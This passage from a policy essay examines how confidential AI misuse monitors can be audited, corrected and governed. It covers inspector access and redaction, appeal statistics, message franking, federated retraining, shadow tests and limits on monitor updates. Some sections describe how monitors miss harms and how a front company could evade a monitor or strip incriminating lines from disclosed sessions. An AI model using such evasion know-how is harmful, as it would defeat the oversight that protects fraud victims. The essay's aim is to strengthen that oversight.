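Goodfire, by contrast, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even if Goodfire is entirely honest, a reader would reasonably discount an assessor's praise for a company that had thought of buying it. OpenAI's protocol includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

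### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

METR had already finished an inspection of this kind at Anthropic. It was studying how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not checking a monitor, but it ran into a problem that anyone inspecting confidential data would face.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's work lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. It interviewed about 15 employees and read internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times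 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help rival developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. It used that right and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

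The notice is useful because readers can see from it where they are relying on METR's word. They can't learn from it whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Still, METR found something that readers of the public documents could not have. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models had been low, but thought the company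 might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

An inspector of a monitor could probably publish more of what matters, since error rates give away so little.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditors took on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that indicate this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, and at the fourth they can rule out any significant deception by the company.

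The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all the most capable AI systems. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where inspectors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

In a low-level audit of the bank's monitor, auditors might accept the operator's word that version 7 is running and test the copy the operator supplies. In a higher-level audit, they would check the hash and the settings file, question the engineers, and draw their own sample of sessions. To rule out deception altogether, they would also need to know that no traffic had bypassed the monitor, which is difficult to establish even with attested hardware.

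Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. An error rate measured on version 7 would expire when version 8 replaced it. An annual report like the Commissioner's could not meet this requirement.

### Capture, small samples and unverifiable conclusions

Inspectors can come to sympathise with the people they inspect, or to depend on them. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it can return only if Anthropic lets it. Its published disagreement is evidence that this dependence hasn't silenced it so far. Rotating inspectors every few years weakens such ties, but it also removes people who have learned where the problems are. Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors, standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a body that audits the auditors.

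Using two inspectors helps outsiders more, because they can check whether the two agree. Suppose two organisations read the same 200 flags and each commits to its verdicts before seeing the other's. If they find 16 and 15 harmful sessions, with 14 in common, outsiders have some reason to trust the labels. If they find 16 and 3, outsiders know that at least one organisation is badly wrong, even without seeing any sessions. The check fails if both organisations depend on the same operator for access.

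Small samples are a harder problem, because inspectors who are allowed to read everything may not have time to. A team the size of METR's has about 1,100 working hours in eleven weeks. In the example of a million sessions a month, it could read all 1,090 flagged sessions in 180 hours and about 11,000 unflagged sessions in the remaining time. Even if none of those 11,000 were harmful, the monitor could still have missed about 270 harmful sessions, and its recall could be as low as 25%.

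Inspectors can use the time better by following leads, such as customers' complaints, and finding out why the monitor failed. An inspector who reads five cases of fraud that the monitor missed, and notices that all five were in Portuguese, has probably learned more than they would have from a random sample.

If inspectors publish their methods, outsiders can check how they drew the sample and calculated the result, but not whether they judged each session correctly. If the report is redacted, the inspectors should state whether the published evidence alone supports their conclusion. A company that expects this statement has a reason to redact less, because a report whose main finding depends on hidden evidence will persuade few people.

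### Contracts that admit no outside reader

All of these arrangements need someone with the power to give the inspector access. British law requires public authorities to give the Commissioner the information needed for the work, and OpenAI and Anthropic could give assessors access to their own records. But an operator that has promised the bank that no outsider will read the bank's sessions can't invite METR to read them, even if it trusts METR.

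The bank itself could still admit an inspector, and its financial regulator may already have the power to demand records. An operator's new contracts could require customers to admit an inspector, but some customers would refuse and buy from a competitor.

A voluntary scheme would also leave out the customers who most need inspecting, because a front company set up to misuse the model would refuse the inspector. Even if nine in ten customers accepted, the published error rates would cover only those customers.

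## Correcting the monitor's decisions and the monitor itself

If an inspector finds that the monitor wrongly flagged a clerk, somebody has to restore the clerk's access to the bank's systems. This doesn't change the monitor, so somebody also has to keep it from making the same mistake again, and retraining it would not alone restore the clerk's access.

### From an alert to a reversal

Suppose the monitor flags a session in which the clerk pasted a scam email and asked the model how the scam works. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the bank's investigators open the session and find that a customer had forwarded the email and the clerk was drafting a warning to other customers. If OpenAI has restricted the bank's account in the meantime, the bank can appeal and choose which parts of the session to show OpenAI's reviewers. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank's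 staff close the alert themselves, and Anthropic describes no further step.

Both routes depend on the bank, so if its investigators misjudge the session, the clerk can only ask them to look again. A right to have the session sent to a neutral reviewer, with customers' details masked, would help the clerk, but neither company's announcement mentions such a right.

Appeals take time to review, so a company may be tempted to discourage them. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a mild version of this on Reddit, where banned users had to supply more information before a moderator looked at their appeal. Moderators viewed only 30% of the initial appeals but granted about as many as in a control group, so the requirement apparently deterred mostly hopeless cases. It might deter more people with good cases at a bank, where the person appealing may be afraid of an employer.

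### Proving that a disclosed session is genuine

A reviewer at OpenAI who receives a session from the bank has no stored copy to compare it with. An honest bank will send the real text, but a front company could delete the incriminating lines first.

Encrypted messaging services have a similar problem when a user reports an abusive message that the service can't read. Facebook popularised a solution called message franking. Barnes (2026), in *MIMI+MLS Protocol*, a draft internet standard for messaging between different companies' services, sets out a version of it:

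1. The sender's app picks a random value and uses it to compute a fingerprint of the message. The random value travels inside the encrypted message, and the fingerprint travels outside it.
2. The service can't read the message, but it combines the fingerprint with the sender's identity, the chat room and the time, and stamps the result using a secret key.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that the fingerprint matches.
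4. To report the message, the recipient sends the service the text, the random value and the stamp. The service recomputes the fingerprint and the stamp to see whether they agree.

A recipient can't frame somebody with an invented message, because it would have a different fingerprint, and the sender can't deny sending a real one. *Outside Looking In* (2022) adds that franking could protect people who report illegal images by letting them show that they had received an image, not sent it.

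The monitor's signed receipts could serve the same purpose for the bank's sessions. If the bank discloses a session and the random value used in its receipt, OpenAI can recompute the receipt's hash without having kept the text.

When messages are checked one at a time, the person reporting can leave some out without the reviewer noticing. In *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, Namavari and Ristenpart (2025) address this by having the service count how many messages each person has sent and received, and include the current counts in every stamp. If the bank disclosed messages 1 to 11 and 13 to 20 of a conversation, the reviewer would see that message 12 was missing. The bank may have a good reason to withhold it, such as a customer's medical details, but the reviewer can at least ask. A report can also disclose too much. *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation in encrypted systems,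 warns that reporting a single abusive message can expose everything else in the session.

Conversations with AI models are harder to authenticate than chats between people, because a user can edit an earlier prompt, ask for a different answer or delete the whole exchange. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that tracks these changes. Each question and answer includes a hash of the one before, so an edited prompt starts a new branch without erasing the old one. A single top hash covers every conversation in the account, and both the user and the server sign it. Deleting a conversation leaves a mark in its place. In a prototype, the extra data took up 0.9% of the storage for 21 KB of text.

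All these methods prove only that the conversation took place as disclosed. A genuine record could still contain a forged letter of permission that an attacker pasted into the session.

### The father whose photographs Google flagged

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed genital swelling in his toddler and photographed it. A nurse asked for pictures for a doctor to review before a video appointment. The father's phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them as possible child abuse. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) identifies him only as Mark.

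A Google reviewer would have looked at the photographs and confirmed the flag. Google closed Mark's account two days after he took them, reported him to NCMEC, and rejected his appeal without explanation. He lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and photographs, as well as his phone number, which was with Google's phone service. The San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in the account and concluded that no crime had occurred, but the investigator couldn't reach Mark because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark appealed again with the police report, and Google rejected that appeal too.

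Google said its reviewers saw no rash or redness in the photographs, and that a later search of the account found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it was probably an innocent family moment. EFF, an American digital rights group, objects that Google's staff went through his whole collection of family photographs.

So Google's reviewers had far more access than anyone at OpenAI would have to a bank's sessions, and they still got it wrong. The facts that mattered were who had asked for the photographs, when, and where Mark had sent them. Google also closed the account of a father in Houston over similar photographs. The police quickly cleared him after he showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician, but he didn't get his account back either. A good appeal process would ask for such messages at the start and require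 any reviewer who found them insufficient to explain why.

The case also shows a flaw in how Google counts errors in its reports to the European Commission. Google counts a flag as wrong only if its own reviewers don't confirm it, so the flag on Mark's photographs would count as correct.

A monitor can correctly flag a file and still lead to a false accusation against the person who uploaded it. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports on Mark Russo, an app developer who uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. Google suspended his accounts. He reported the dataset, which led to its removal, but he couldn't get back into his accounts for months. The reviewer needed to know where the files had come from, and a more accurate image classifier wouldn't have provided that information.

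### What appeals reveal about errors

Appeals bring wrong accusations to light but not missed frauds, and many people who are wrongly banned never appeal. Anthropic's published figures for all its users give an idea of how few do:

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals won | 1,700 | 42,000 |
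| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals won | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Appeals won as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

If the people who didn't appeal in 2026 were as likely to be innocent as those who did, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. That estimate is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. Counting only the 42,000 successful appeals probably gives an estimate that is much too low.

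Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, argue that such figures are poor estimates but useful as a minimum. However few people appeal, and whatever their reasons, the number of wrong decisions can't be smaller than the number the company has admitted:

wrong decisions ≥ (1 − q) × reversals

Here q is the share of reversals that weren't admissions of error, such as accounts restored out of goodwill. In their example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of a million. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals weren't admissions of error. An overseer can check this without reading any content. But the reversals must be of decisions counted in the total, and Anthropic's half-yearly figures may mix appeals from one period with bans from another.

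The check also needs a target that the company declares beforehand. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish an indicator of accuracy but not to set a target, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave one when it announced its monitoring system. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta present only theory and haven't tried the method on real records.

Their method excludes reversals based on evidence that the original decision-maker didn't have. For a monitor, these reversals are worth counting separately. If the bank wins an appeal just by disclosing the session, the monitor misread text it already had, and the engineers should retrain it. If the bank wins by producing a client's letter, the monitor lacked information, and the better remedy may be a list of authorised security tests that the monitor can consult.

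Confirmed complaints from victims also give a minimum for how much harm the monitor missed. In the earlier example, customers' complaints revealed 40 frauds. The monitor had flagged 30 of them, so it missed at least 10.

If engineers retrained the monitor only on successful appeals, every example would be a session that it should have passed. It would probably flag fewer sessions, complaints would fall, and nobody would notice the additional frauds it missed.

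### Finding the cause of a fault

The engineers can often diagnose a fault without seeing any sessions if the bank's investigators record why each flag was wrong. Suppose the investigators label 200 flags, find 184 false alarms, and choose a reason for each from a fixed list:

| Reason for the false alarm | Number |
|---|---|
| Staff quoted a scam in order to warn about it | 92 |
| Authorised security test | 40 |
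| Mixed languages | 20 |
| Other | 32 |

Half of the false alarms come from staff quoting scams, and the engineers can write their own examples of these. They know less about the 32 cases under "other", which may include a fault that nobody thought to put on the list. The bank could describe a few of those cases in general terms, disclose one or two with identifying details removed, or use a privately trained text generator to produce similar ones. There are too few missed frauds for the engineers to learn much from such a table, so for those they depend more on the bank's willingness to disclose whole sessions.

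### Retraining without collecting the sessions

If invented examples don't fix the fault, the engineers may need to train the monitor on real sessions. In federated learning, each bank trains a copy of the monitor on its own labelled sessions and sends back only the changes to the weights, which the operator averages. Those changes can still reveal something about the sessions, so the system adds noise to provide differential privacy.

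The loss of accuracy depends heavily on who adds the noise. *Private Computation Space* (2026) reports on federated learning for agriculture, which without noise was nearly as accurate as training on all the data in one place. Adding noise once, to the combined result, was workable. When each participant added noise before sending anything, the model for one task, marking out regions in images, did worse than a model trained at a single site. The other task reached nearly full accuracy only with a much weaker privacy guarantee. Banks would therefore do better to let a TEE or a cryptographic protocol combine their changes and add the noise.

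The number of participants also matters. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), which used hospital data, found that with only five participants in each round, hiding a participant's whole contribution made ε too large to be useful. The researchers instead protected individual records, which still made training take 4.1 times as long (2,012 seconds instead of 486). Five banks could probably protect individual sessions this way, but they probably couldn't hide which bank had a fraud problem.

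*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's new arrangement for its Android keyboard. Phones upload encrypted training data with a policy naming the exact programs that may process it. A key service running in TEEs gives the decryption key only to those programs, and a public log lists them. Google's keyboard models now train faster and are more accurate than under the old system, with smaller privacy budgets.

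The system also prevents a training run from restarting at a state saved before its latest published model. Such a restart would release a second version of that model with fresh noise, and comparing the two would reveal more about the data. For example, a run that publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206 can restart only from rounds 200 to 205.

That is good evidence that private training can work on a large scale. But a keyboard learns from what millions of people type, while a monitor may have only 100 harmful sessions a month to learn from. The noise added in private training could hide rare harms, and none of these results measures recall on them. Training on synthetic sessions would avoid exposing the real ones, but it probably has the same weakness.

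### Changing the threshold

Changing the threshold takes much less work than retraining, and a program can predict how the number of flags will change without anybody reading a session. In the earlier example, eight of the ten frauds that the monitor missed were among 9,910 sessions that scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to include them would raise recall from 90% to 98%. It would also raise the number of flags from 1,090 to 11,000 a month and cut precision from 8% to 0.9%. At ten minutes a flag, the bank would need about ten more investigators.

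False alarms burden the bank, while missed cases harm the victims of fraud. If the operator or the bank sets the threshold alone, it will hear mostly from people annoyed by false alarms, so an overseer should ask for the reasons whenever the threshold goes up.

### A shadow test

Before version 8 replaces version 7, both can screen the same sessions, with only version 7's flags taking effect. A program records the sessions on which the two disagree, and the bank's investigators then label only those sessions, without knowing which version flagged them.

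Suppose the versions disagree on 400 sessions, and version 8 is right on 260 of them. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and version 8 would be right on about 200. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

(260 − 140) / √400 = 120 / 20 = 6

A result at least this lopsided would happen by chance about once in 500 million tests. This is strong evidence that version 8 is better on the sessions where the two versions differ, and collecting it takes only about 67 hours of labelling.

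But the overall score can hide a loss of recall, because nearly all of the 400 sessions are harmless. Suppose they break down like this:

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Version 8 right, version 7 wrong | 4 | 256 |
| Version 7 right, version 8 wrong | 8 | 132 |

Version 8 raises 124 fewer false alarms, but it catches 86 of the month's 100 harmful sessions instead of 90. The versions disagreed on only twelve harmful sessions, which is too few to show that version 8's recall is really worse, so the overseer should run seeded attacks through both versions before approving the change. The test also gives no information about the six frauds that both versions missed, because the versions agreed on those and nobody labelled them.

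A shadow test lets version 8 read sealed data before anyone has approved it for regular use. The bank therefore has to authorise the test separately, and version 8's verdicts should go only to the program that compares them.

### Who may change the monitor

In a confidential computing system, whoever controls the key server decides which versions can read the data. Anthropic acknowledges this in a document on confidential inference and says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run independent key servers. For example, if the bank, the operator and an outside auditor each held part of the key, any two of them could approve version 8, but the operator couldn't approve it alone.

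Each approved version needs a new attestation. Google's keyboard system is stricter, because the policy attached to each upload lists the only programs that may ever read it. Under that rule, a new version of the monitor could read only sessions recorded after its approval, so a monitor with a 30-day window would need 30 days before it could read a full window again. A program in Google's system can also load settings while it runs, without publishing them. Daly and colleagues point out that auditors can inspect how the program uses those settings. But if a text monitor loaded its instructions this way, the operator could change what it searched for without changing the program's hash.

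Banks also need notice of updates to the monitor. OpenAI promises to share updates to Private Safety Processing early, but its preview doesn't specify a notice period. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) gave customers 15 days to object to a new subprocessor (another company that would handle their data), and a similar period could apply to monitor updates. A regional bank would struggle to assess a new version every month by itself, so several banks might jointly pay one reviewer.

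If version 8 of the monitor starts flagging every loan application, the operator must be able to return to version 7 quickly. But an attacker who knew of a security flaw in version 5 would want to restore that version, so the key server should keep the last good version available and reject older ones with known faults.

A change needed to stop an attack already under way can't wait 15 days, and neither company has published a procedure for emergency changes. One workable rule would let the operator make an urgent change at once and record it in a public log. The change would lapse after seven days unless the other parties approved it.

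### When an update widens the search

An operator that can update the monitor within an hour can respond to a new attack in that time, but it can also make the monitor search for something else or pass on more of what it reads.

Scanning for child abuse images has widened in this way. Microsoft released PhotoDNA, which matches copies of known images, in 2009. Google developed a classifier that could recognise new images in 2018, and by 2022 the European Union was considering a law that would also have AI look for grooming in private messages. Each step had a serious case behind it, since matching known images can't find a child whom nobody has identified. NCMEC said it alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. The New York Times reported that they included the sons of the two fathers whom the police cleared.

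Contracts don't necessarily limit such changes. OpenAI's 2024 addendum allowed it to process customers' data for "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring", which could cover almost any new category of misuse. A better agreement would set different conditions for different changes:

| Change | Example | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Retraining on fraud in Portuguese | An auditor tests it, and the bank gets notice |
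| New threshold | Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 | The bank agrees to the expected number of flags |
| Emergency fix | A rule against an attack found this morning | It lapses after seven days unless approved |
| New category | Searching for leaks to journalists | The bank consents in writing |
| New output | Sending an excerpt with each alert | The bank consents and signs a new contract |

Software can enforce the last condition. If a small separate program controls what leaves the TEE, the operator can replace the monitor's weights every week while that program and its hash stay the same.

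A new category of flagged behaviour is harder to detect, because a hash shows that the weights have changed but not what the monitor now flags. An auditor could keep a set of harmless but sensitive test sessions, such as a clerk organising a union or drafting a complaint to a regulator, and run them through every new version. If version 7 flags none of them and version 8 flags 30, someone has to explain why. The auditor will catch only the kinds of expansion that the tests cover.

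Giving data holders a veto also lets a front company that has learned to evade version 7 stay on that version forever. The operator therefore needs the right to stop serving its most capable models to a customer who refuses an approved repair. But it shouldn't be able to use that right against a bank that refuses a new category or a new output, because the bank's consent would then mean very little.
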